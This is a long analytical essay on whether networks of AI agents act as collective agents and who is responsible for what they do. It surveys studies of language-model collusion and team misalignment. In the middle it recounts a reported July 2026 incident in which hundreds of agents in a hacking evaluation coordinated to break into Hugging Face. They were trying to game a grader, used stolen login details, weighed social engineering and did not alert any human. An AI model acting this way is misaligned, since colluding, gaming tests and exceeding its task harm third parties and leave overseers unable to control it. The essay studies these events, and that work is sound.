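| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result was certain to be good because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a sum of the same form as the country's utility. The country therefore behaves as the formula requires, and the remaining error comes from the network's estimates. Median voting does not guarantee that the country will behave this way.

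Under the random dictator, the country follows a single person at any given moment, which is close to what the constitutive claim requires. The predictions in this table still fail because the next draw brings someone with different preferences. A permanent dictator would be easy to predict, since her utility has the same form as a country's. The test depends on a country's goals being stable, so having one person in charge helps only if she stays in charge.

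The percentages make the simulation look like a harder test than it was. Once we fix D/B for each country, we can find values of A/B that fit any pollution levels. If the first country had stayed at 2.5 while the second fell to 1, the model would still have fit with new A's of 8.5 and 5.5. The neural network received the changes to all 1,000 citizens together, so it could learn to adjust the A's in this way. Almost any voting method with predictable results might then have passed. A fairer test would let each country's A depend only on its own citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues call the example a theoretical illustration and a proof of concept.

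Freedom to choose the goals is also a problem in tests where the analyst does not know them at the start. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) describes a test in which an analyst varies the constraints on several agents and records how each responds. The analyst then calculates whether any set of goals would make all these responses Pareto-efficient, meaning no agent could have done better without another doing worse. If no set of goals would, the group is not coordinating in this sense. But some set will often fit when there are only a few observations, so a group may pass by chance.

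### When the parts cannot add up to an agent

Sometimes we want to know that a group is not an agent. For example, one proposal for supervising AI systems has two of them debate each other in front of a judge, and it could fail if the two were secretly working together. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a first result of this kind, Proposition 16, which has three conditions:

1. The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
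2. The translation never merges two different observations that the would-be agent's decision depends on.
3. Every part of the would-be agent has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are.

If all three conditions hold, the group is not a non-trivial agent, because such an agent's policy would differ between at least two settings of the simple model. The first condition means that we can produce any two of these settings by changing the detailed model. The third means that the parts respond to each observation in the same way in both settings, and the second means that the translation cannot make these responses look different. The group's policy is therefore the same in all settings.

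We need the second condition because a coarse description can make a fixed policy appear to change. Suppose two guards always let in staff and turn away strangers. If our simple model records only that a person arrived, the guards will seem to become stricter in a week when many strangers turn up.

The proposition implies that the sprinkler circuit with three sensors is not a non-trivial agent, because each sensor follows a fixed rule. The same is true of the three software checkers if each always applies the same rule to its files. A group can therefore reach a decision that none of its members shares and still fail this test.

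Language models are harder to classify. A language model may behave differently after reading a message from another agent, although nobody has altered the model or its instructions. We could count the message as an observation, in which case the language model is applying its old policy to something new, or as part of the circumstances, in which case the policy has changed. Proposition 16 might rule out most groups of today's agents under the first reading, provided that the simple model also kept track of every message, but it would rule out very few under the second.

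### No human in the definition

None of these conditions requires a human being, and the actor and the critic, both programs, pass the test together. If passing were enough to count as acting, the constitutive claim would be false. But Jørgensen and colleagues explicitly do not treat rational, goal-driven behaviour as the whole of agency.

A Kantian could accept every prediction in the advertising example and still deny that the program acts, because it never considers whether the chain ought to be selling dehumidifiers to people who don't need them. Correct predictions about its adverts, however many, would not show that it can consider this. To find out, we would have to give it an argument against selling them and see whether it responded to that argument. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings act would not be persuaded by the predictions either.

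The test does undermine a weaker idea that makes the constitutive claim attractive, namely that without a person in charge there are only events, as when a cellar floods. We can predict what the actor and the critic will do by asking what would best achieve a goal that belongs to neither of them. We cannot predict where floodwater will go in this way unless we choose its goal afterwards to fit.

The test may also admit groups that List and Pettit would exclude. Jørgensen and colleagues note that people might regard a market, or insects together with the flowers they pollinate, as a collective agent even though the members have different objectives. An intervention could help decide such cases. For example, one could fix the price of bread and see whether the market finds another way to save wheat.

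### Measurements on groups of language models

Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language-model agents but did not test any, though other researchers have made related measurements. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses, do not know how many of them there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond to "too high" in the same way, the total falls too far and then rises again, so some of them have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

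Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but none provides alone. If you toss two coins, neither coin by itself tells you whether they match, but the two together do. One of his measures was

score = I(V now; V next) − sum over all agents of I(X now; V next)

where V is the group's error, X is one agent's guess, and I is how much knowing the first thing tells us about the second. A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do, even when we add up what each of them tells us.

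Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had a persona with a job and a personality. In the third, they had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. The typical score was above zero in all three conditions. However, only about 3.5% of the groups had scores that were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. Another measure tested how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. It was clearly above zero only for agents told to think about the others. Riedl concluded that this instruction turned a collection of individuals into an integrated group. However, these groups did not solve the game significantly more often, and he tested only one task.

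Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, have since proposed that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. This would make many loose claims about groups testable, but synergy is not the same as agency, since the two coins have synergy but no goal. A rowing crew that pulls in perfect time has very little synergy, because you can infer what the rest are doing from any one rower's stroke, yet you can easily predict the crew by treating it as one agent trying to win.

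Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, came closer to measuring a group's goals. They gave language-model agents cooperative tasks, such as sharing out software jobs or transferring patients between hospitals, and calculated how far the agents' choices fell short of a cooperative solution. To describe agents that might be colluding, they treated each one as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) × the shared objective + λ × the colluders' objective

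An agent with λ = 0 acts entirely for the whole group, and one with λ = 1 acts only for the colluders' aim. The auditor uses λ to describe how the agents behave, just as we might describe a country as maximising a utility, and the agents do not calculate any of this themselves.

Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models, and most showed some tendency to collude when two agents had a secret channel, even though nobody had told them to. But agents often planned in their messages to collude and then chose non-collusive actions, so someone who read only the messages would have found a conspiracy that hardly affected the result. Poor results alone do not prove collusion either, because clumsy agents also fall short of the best solution.

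Another approach is to compare a team with a single copy of the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 12 consulting and software tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than the model alone, but kept less closely to the ethical guidelines Anthropic had trained the model to follow. Testing one member of a team is therefore not enough to find out how the team will balance its goals.

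A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), tested teams of nine agents on writing a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but meeting both targets was impossible. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs the model wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

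Srinivasan and colleagues found that members of the sepsis team were less likely than a single copy of the model to test the finished program on real data, notice the missed cases, or try to fix them. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single copy on this task, though they explained much less on the news task. The gap closed most reliably when the agent managing the project wrote a safety document and made one of the coders responsible for the safety of the whole program. In the original team, each coder had finished its own part and none was looking after the patients. It therefore seems more likely that the team had no settled view about missed cases than that it acted as one agent that cared more about money than a single copy does and had decided to accept them.

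## Did the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 act as a group?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had launched them to take a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of practice software. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but they found each other, divided up work, and made rules about who could do what. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The view that a network acts only when a person directs it therefore has to account for this attack.

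Most of what we know about how the agents organised themselves comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help on a message board that other agents could see. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

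Many of the agents were trying to pass impossible tasks. They wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to find clues about the grader at Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for the company. The next day, another breakthrough made the company's systems easier to enter, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

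### Who gave the orders?

The agent that posted the first message later handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the most prominent coordinator on the board and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and that its share fell from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

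But this agent did not lead the attack. Other agents did, including the one that had got furthest into Hugging Face's systems. The prominent coordinator sent some assignments connected with the attack, in case the company's computers were running the practice software, and seems to have lost interest when it found no sign that they were.

METR also had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined the attack in its early stage because of what another agent had found, not because anyone had sent them.

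### Rules, refusals and a veto

The agents developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could claim ownership of something, tell others not to change it for the time being, or veto a plan. In one case, a team shared a file that only its owner, B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Another agent, D, had a copy, but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked at how long a teammate had waited in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and held off from making changes.

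The rules often worked less well than this. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as permission. Another found that someone had changed shared code despite its instruction to hold, and concluded that whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

Agents also asked each other to run experiments that would help the others but could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. One agent that had promised to run such an experiment reasoned, "We should obey collective", but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to honour its commitment, and it decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. A different agent had proposed a kind of risky experiment but called off its own attempt because it might fail its task for too little benefit.

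A few agents objected on moral grounds. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, while another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but otherwise carried on. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes a further refusal from OpenAI's report, in which an agent called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't". Such refusals were rare. One more typical agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

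When agents had doubts, they sometimes raised them on the board. One agent, which had access to a stranger's email account, considered writing to the owner of a private dataset and asked the team to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent seems to have obeyed. The vetoing agent had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face login details, so its objections were selective.

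METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. At least one agent worried about an exposed key instead called on the board to contain the problem.

### How far to trust the record

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

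The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR found that its AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and warns that they may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. One automated search looked for team structures, but the investigators had no time to read much of its output. The number of messages is therefore more reliable evidence than the story of B and D, and any such story may not be typical.

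### Bound by their own rules

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that the agents, by interacting, produced a social order that came to have authority over them and constrained them as if it came from outside. He calls this self-transcendence. For example, an agent marks a file as on hold, others copy the practice, and an agent that arrives the next day finds a rule it has to take into account. The agent that tried to delay its experiment is good evidence for this view, because another agent could use its promise against it.

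Grinbaum distinguishes the message board, which only stores messages, from what he calls the Board, the social entity that the agents formed by using it. Nobody created the Board deliberately. It outlasted individual agents and gave them different roles, and they treated what it prescribed as a reason to act.

He does not claim that it was a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions. He compares its independence from its members to that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them. The comparison is fair, but it shows that self-transcendence is weak evidence of agency, since a queue makes people wait their turn without trying to do anything.

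Grinbaum thinks the idea that the Board had a single will came from the way people told the story. News reports described a swarm, a hive mind and a "hierarchical quasi-government". The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* described the swarm as doing whatever it took to achieve "its goal". Grinbaum accuses reporters of turning the Board into a character who wanted and decided things, but not of inventing it.

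His title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a plan. The records contain no such oath. The first message on the main board was only a request for help, but someone could easily retell it as the moment when many agents became one.

### A crowd with teams in it

Another comparison, made by Simon (2026) in *The Crowd in the Machine*, is with people after an earthquake, who lose their usual means of communication, gather on whatever channel still works, and improvise rules and roles there. Simon thinks the agents did much the same. He also notes that agents that can check each other's identities may still share a false belief, as these did about the grader, and may do things together that nobody has authorised.

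An improvising crowd can act together without being a group agent, as Pettit's strangers do when they rescue a child from the sea. The Board had more continuity than those strangers, because it kept the same aim for several days and found new ways to pursue it while agents came and went. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why. The attack dwindled, partly because it had produced nothing useful about the grader, but by 13 July a different agent was coordinating some of the remaining agents.

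The Board still had no way to settle its position as a group. Company directors who disagree can vote, but these agents mostly posted their plans and waited for objections. A single veto stopped the email, but the attack went ahead even though some agents refused to join it. If one of them had vetoed the attack, there might still have been no fact about whether the Board as a whole opposed it.

By List and Pettit's standards, the 1,200 agents were probably not a group agent, though a smaller team among them could still be one. The team that shared a file is a better candidate because it had an owner, a way to raise objections, and precedents for what D should do when the owner disappeared.

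Some of the agents also came close to what Gilbert calls a joint commitment, because they treated a promise to the others as something an agent could not cancel on its own. A program can evidently be persuaded not to change its plans, but this does not settle whether it can really be committed to anything.

### The test that nobody ran

Nobody has applied the causal test for collective agency to these agents, and doing so would require more than a record of what they did.

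The agents at least looked like one agent from outside. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, thought "the agent" had been mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". Dennett might take this as a sign that the intentional stance works on the whole group. But Carreira was explaining the break-in afterwards, when it is much easier to find a goal that fits.

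The risky experiments suggest a better test. A single agent that cared equally about every task would run an experiment whenever the expected gain to all the tasks exceeded the loss to one, whereas separate agents that cared mainly about their own tasks would volunteer only when they had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and one volunteer reasoned that its prospects were close to nothing. This fits both models, because a single agent would also sacrifice its least promising tasks first. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to find agents with good prospects, vary how many others would benefit, and see whether they volunteered more often as that number rose.

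*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) instead models the incident as a population of separate agents. In a mean field game, each player responds to what the whole population is doing, as a driver chooses a route according to the traffic. If this kind of model predicted the agents' behaviour as well as a single-agent model did, we would have less reason to think the group had a goal of its own.

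Researchers have since tried to reproduce parts of the incident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that agents started to coordinate when one line in their configuration listed a shared message board. This is evidence about what makes such agents work together, but not about whether they then act as a group. The original agents would be hard to test now because OpenAI has deactivated the research model that most of them ran on.

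### Everything that made a difference

Under relational theories, it is easy to identify agents in these events. By Latour's criterion, each program was an actor, and so were the message board and the impossible tasks, since without them most of the programs would have had little reason to ask for help. Soltanzadeh could add that agency existed at several levels, because a single agent affected what the others tried, a team affected what the Board knew, and the 700 attackers together affected what Hugging Face's staff did.

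This is useful for preventing another attack, because it draws attention to things like that line of configuration. But it does not show whether the attackers acted as a group. If 700 agents that had no information about each other had all broken into Hugging Face on the same day, they would also have had a combined effect on its staff.

### Launching is not directing

No person seems to have directed the attack. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI found out when it asked for the login details to be cancelled and learned that they already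 had been.

People had nevertheless done much to make the attack possible. They trained the models, chose the test, and ran it with reduced safeguards. A researcher told METR that the training had included working with other agents in some cases. This may have mattered. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a reproduction in which agents contacted each other much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate, though the paper calls this evidence crude.

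OpenAI's staff also had some warning. Earlier agents had caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation, and OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI may be responsible for the harm because it let the agents run, but letting them run is different from telling them to attack.

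The constitutive claim therefore implies that the network did not act when it broke into Hugging Face, which is hard to accept. The agents went there because of a false belief about the grader. This looks like a mistake, and on Davidson's account only something that acts intentionally can make a mistake. The agents also seemed to weigh reasons when they asked whether to send an email and then did not send it. A defender of the claim could reply that the agents' stated reasons may not have caused their behaviour, as Grinbaum also warns, but this does not show that a deliberator has to be human.

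Counting the launch as direction has the same problem as saying that the hardware chain's director ordered the dehumidifiers. Johnson's view that machines act together with their makers and users fits better but is still strained. Her landmine explodes underfoot as its makers intended, whereas OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI's staff wanted to know whether each agent could break into practice software, and by 11 July hundreds of them were breaking into another company.

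## Who is responsible when no person made the decision?

Nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company could still reasonably ask who was responsible. The hardware chain might face the same question on a smaller scale. Suppose one of the 400 dehumidifiers overheats and burns down a customer's kitchen. The director has never heard of that product, the engineer wrote instructions that seemed sensible, and the finance department entered the right budget. The customer may feel sure that someone has wronged her but be unable to say who.

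### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. In his view, we traditionally hold the operator responsible if the machine works as its maker said it would, and the maker responsible if it does not. If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, we blame him, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Both judgements assume that somebody could predict and control what the thing would do. A machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so Matthias concluded that we cannot fairly hold either responsible. He thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it seems we can fairly hold no one responsible.

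According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the less people can directly control a machine, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for what it does.

List denies, though, that unpredictability is enough by itself to excuse makers and operators. A man who lets a bull loose in a street market can predict that it will knock over some stalls, even if he cannot predict which ones. A real responsibility gap exists only if everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. Some philosophers think AI more often creates the opposite problem, in which so many people are partly responsible that it is hard to deal with them all. The kitchen fire might be an example, if the director never asked whether the system checked for safety recalls, the engineer never thought of it, and the supplier kept quiet about earlier fires.

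### Arguing backwards from blame

When nobody seems responsible, it is tempting to close the gap with an argument like this:

1. Someone must answer for what the network did.
2. People answer only for what they themselves do.
3. Software cannot answer for anything.
4. So what the network did was really some person's action.

This argument starts from the responsibility claim and reaches a conclusion close to the constitutive claim. It probably explains much of the appeal of saying that the director ordered the dehumidifiers when he signed the form.

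The second premise is false if answering for something includes paying for it. In many legal systems, a woman who keeps a tiger has to pay if it escapes and mauls a postman, even if she locked it in a strong cage. She has to pay although she didn't maul him herself. Employers likewise pay for damage their drivers cause while working, which lawyers call vicarious liability. It is probably fair to make the tiger's owner pay because she decided to keep a tiger. The chain decided to run the purchasing network, so it could owe its customer a new kitchen even if nobody there decided to sell her a dangerous machine.

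The second premise is more plausible if answering for something means taking the blame for it. But then the first premise is doubtful, because some harms are nobody's fault, however much we want someone to blame. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, imagines a stampede in a town centre, caused by an unusual and unforeseeable pattern of foot traffic. People are hurt, but the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved reasonably, so no one is to blame. List uses the case against another hasty argument, that groups must be responsible for some harms because otherwise nobody would be.

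### Tracking and tracing

Another approach is to decide in advance that we will not use systems for which nobody could answer. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, thinking mainly of autonomous weapons, set out two conditions for what they called meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
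- Tracing: one can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. This person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and to understand that others may rightly blame her for its effects.

They adapted these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls what she does if it results from a process that responds to reasons and is her own.

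Neither condition requires anyone to approve each step. A well-designed system could meet both while everyone is asleep, and a clerk who approves forty payments without reading them doesn't help it meet either. A network could therefore be under meaningful human control even though no person directed what it did. So one can accept meaningful human control as a standard without accepting the constitutive claim that a network needs a deliberating human in order to act.

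Both conditions are harder to meet when agents delegate to each other. Suppose the director cares about his customers' safety, so the engineer instructs the forecasting agent to avoid any dehumidifier model under recall. The forecasting agent sends the negotiating agent an order for 400 dehumidifiers without passing on the warning, and the negotiating agent buys the cheapest model, which is under recall. The negotiating agent followed its own instructions, but the network did not respond to the director's reason. Testing the agents one at a time might not reveal this, so the engineer would have to add a model to the recall list and see whether the final order changed.

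Tracing can fail because different people understand different things. The engineer understands each program but has never considered what the three might do together on a wet night. The director knows that customers will blame him if his goods catch fire, but he only vaguely understands what he approved. The condition requires one person in a position to understand both. If the negotiating agent also hires another company's program to compare suppliers, some of the people who might be responsible may never have heard of the hardware chain.

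The chain could deal with this by having someone study the whole network and take responsibility for it before switching it on. Investigators would also need good records. List endorses Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box" that, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would record what a system senses and its relevant internal states. Such a record could show which agent failed to pass on the warning, but it would not settle which person should have prevented the failure.

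### Outcomes that nobody produced alone

Soltanzadeh, who defines agency as impact, thinks the tracing condition works only when people and machines function independently. Suppose a buyer for a retail chain sets stock targets every morning after reading an agent's forecasts, and the agent learns from her targets. When the forecast is high, she raises her target, which leads the agent to raise its next forecast. By December the chain is overstocked, with 9,000 dehumidifiers. According to Soltanzadeh, we cannot trace such an outcome to a single person or machine, because it emerged from their interaction.

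He also thinks the word "control" is misleading here, because it implies influence in one direction, while the buyer and the program influence each other. The tracking condition has a similar problem. It requires the program to respond to the buyer's reasons, but she wants more dehumidifiers partly because the program predicted higher sales.

This may be a fair description of the buyer, but the tracing condition can be met by finding the person who designed or authorised the arrangement, even if no one produced the outcome alone. The engineer set the forecasts and targets to feed into each other, and she could have known that two parties who copy each other's estimates may push them up indefinitely. In the same way, someone who organises a bicycle race and sends 200 riders down a narrow alley is responsible for the pile-up, even if nobody can tell which rider started it.

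List allows for this reply by distinguishing three roles that can make people responsible for what an AI system does. They may operate it knowingly and willingly, authorise it, or design it. Nobody at the hardware chain knowingly operated the system to buy 400 dehumidifiers, but the director authorised the system and the engineer designed it.

If nobody was in a position to foresee the problem, the system fails the tracing condition, and someone who accepts the standard will say that the chain should not have used it. Soltanzadeh's best response is that if people and machines influence each other in most offices and hospitals, we might have to give up a lot of useful technology to keep every outcome traceable.

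### The nearest person

Tracing responsibility can also stop too early, at whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator had little control over the system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

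One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let out cooling water, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. They then cut the flow of emergency water, which made the accident worse. The operators took much of the blame for their mistake, although someone else had designed the panel that made it easy to make.

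The hardware chain could easily create a moral crumple zone. It could ask its clerk to approve every order, give him twenty seconds for each one, and not show him the recall list. After the fire, he would be on record as having approved the purchase. If a careful and competent person in his position would not have prevented the harm, the clerk would be blamed only for being there. The tracing condition, properly applied, would protect him because it requires someone who is in a position to understand what the system can do.

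AIhub describes a similar danger for people who work with AI agents. Calling these systems autonomous hides the human work behind them, but the workers can still be held liable.

### The people or the company

Blaming individuals works well when one of them did something clearly wrong, such as hiding the earlier fires, but less well when many people were each slightly careless. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that its operating company was sloppy from top to bottom, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the scale of the disaster. List thinks we should have been able to hold the company itself responsible.

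He gives three conditions for holding anything responsible. It must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and be guided by them, have access to the information it needs to make those judgements, and have control over what it chooses. A large company might meet these conditions if it has an ethics committee that can learn about a dangerous product and stop the company from selling it. These conditions are stricter than his conditions for being an agent, which do not require moral judgement.

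The chain is the most practical party to hold responsible for the kitchen fire. It installed the network, profits from it, could have required it to check for recalls, and presumably has insurance. We can hold the chain liable without deciding whether its three programs acted as one agent. But a company feels no guilt, and shareholders who knew nothing about the purchase may end up paying its fines. The chain's liability should therefore not excuse an engineer who knew about the recalls and ignored them.

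### People and programs together

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, asks what happens when AI agents take over many of the jobs in an organisation. He starts with a group made up entirely of people. Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products, and an official report found that the state had covered this up. Many individuals were at fault, but perhaps each only slightly. He thinks the British state may be the only agent fully to blame for a harm on this scale.

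In his view, an organisation can be culpable because it grasps moral matters through its members. We don't consider a dog guilty of dirtying a carpet, because it doesn't understand right and wrong, and many philosophers think current AI systems don't either. If they are right, a group of humans and AI systems has to rely on its humans for moral understanding. The group is culpable for a particular action only if it could have applied that understanding to the action, which requires humans in the right positions, not just somewhere in the group.

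Suppose the hardware chain replaces everyone except the shop assistants with software. The assistants know that it is wrong to sell things that catch fire, so in a sense the chain knows it too. But if the assistants have no influence over purchasing, the chain may not be blameworthy for what it buys. Storrs-Fox's theory therefore allows a group to act without people, but requires people for the group to be blameworthy.

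Storrs-Fox objects to blaming the human members as a group and leaving out the software, because these people may not form a group agent by themselves. A company's left-handed employees, for example, usually have no goals and take no actions as a group, since they work together only as part of the whole company. This would still be true if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees.

His theory may give companies a bad incentive, because a company could become less blameworthy by removing people from its decisions. We could still blame the managers who removed them, but if many managers were involved, each might again be only slightly at fault. Storrs-Fox recommends requiring AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups, and structuring these groups so that they can be responsible. He does not say exactly which roles people would need to fill.

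### The software, or someone who agrees to pay for it

List's three conditions do not mention human beings, so an AI system could meet them in principle. In 2021 he thought there was still a large gap between pursuing goals and being a moral agent. Today's language models readily make moral judgements, and a few of the agents in July refused on moral grounds to join the attack. But this does not show that such judgements reliably guide what they do.

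It is also unclear what holding the purchasing agents responsible would involve. They own no money, so the chain would pay any fine, and deleting them would not rebuild the kitchen. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, makes a similar point about compensation. A company that holds the funds to pay for its software's mistakes is bearing ordinary corporate responsibility.

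List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are themselves moral agents or there is a liability-transfer arrangement, under which a person or company answers for what the system does. List also discusses strict liability, which would make owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. He thinks this would encourage companies to build safer systems and buy insurance.

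*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that this would be unfair. The gap exists because nobody was fully responsible, so the arrangement makes someone pay as if they were. This is especially troubling when everyone benefits from the technology, as with software that diagnoses diseases better than doctors. The paper suggests a no-fault insurance scheme for medical AI, which would compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable.

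This objection is weaker for the hardware chain, which chose to use the network for its own profit and can decide whether the savings are worth the risk of paying for a kitchen. According to the reply, even if people could accept liability as a condition of permission to create AI, we would still need to identify someone who could justifiably accept it. This is hard for medical software that keeps learning after a hospital has bought it, since the developer no longer keeps track of it and the hospital may not notice every change. An insurance scheme makes more sense there, especially one that charges developers more if their software hurts more patients.

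### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that some responsibility gaps are unavoidable once AI agents become autonomous enough. They consider groups of people and programs that influence each other, and try to give each member a share of the responsibility for every type of outcome. They propose four axioms that the shares should satisfy:

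- Attributability: a member has a share only if it made a causal difference to the outcome.
- Foreseeability Bound: a member's share is no greater than the probability of the outcome, given what the member knew and did.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem is about mixed cycles, loops of influence that include at least one person and one program. The buyer and the forecasting agent form a mixed cycle of two. Each program in a cycle has a compound autonomy score, the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One number measures how likely the program is to do things its human supervisor would not approve. The other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

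Let a be the lowest compound autonomy of any program in a mixed cycle, and let n be the number of members in the smallest mixed cycle. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of this cycle, so by Attributability nobody else can have a share. They also argue that no member can give such an outcome a probability higher than 1 − a. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can be higher than this either, so

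total of all shares ≤ n × (1 − a)

Completeness requires the total to be 1. This is impossible if

a > 1 − 1/n

The Accountability Horizon for a cycle of n members is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two members and 0.75 for four. Suppose the buyer no longer sees the forecasts. She sends her targets to the forecasting agent, which passes its estimate to the negotiating agent. The negotiating agent sends an invoice to the paying agent, which reports the day's spending back to her, completing a cycle of four. If a is 0.8, each member can have a share of at most 0.2, so the shares add up to at most 0.8 and at least a fifth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

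Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of a trading firm whose smallest mixed cycle has three members. The firm's threshold is about 0.667 and its lowest compound autonomy is 0.621, so it is just possible to assign full responsibility. If that autonomy score rises to 0.7, 10% of the responsibility has no owner. They conclude that better audits cannot solve the problem unless the audits make the agents less autonomous. They checked their predictions on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but note that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

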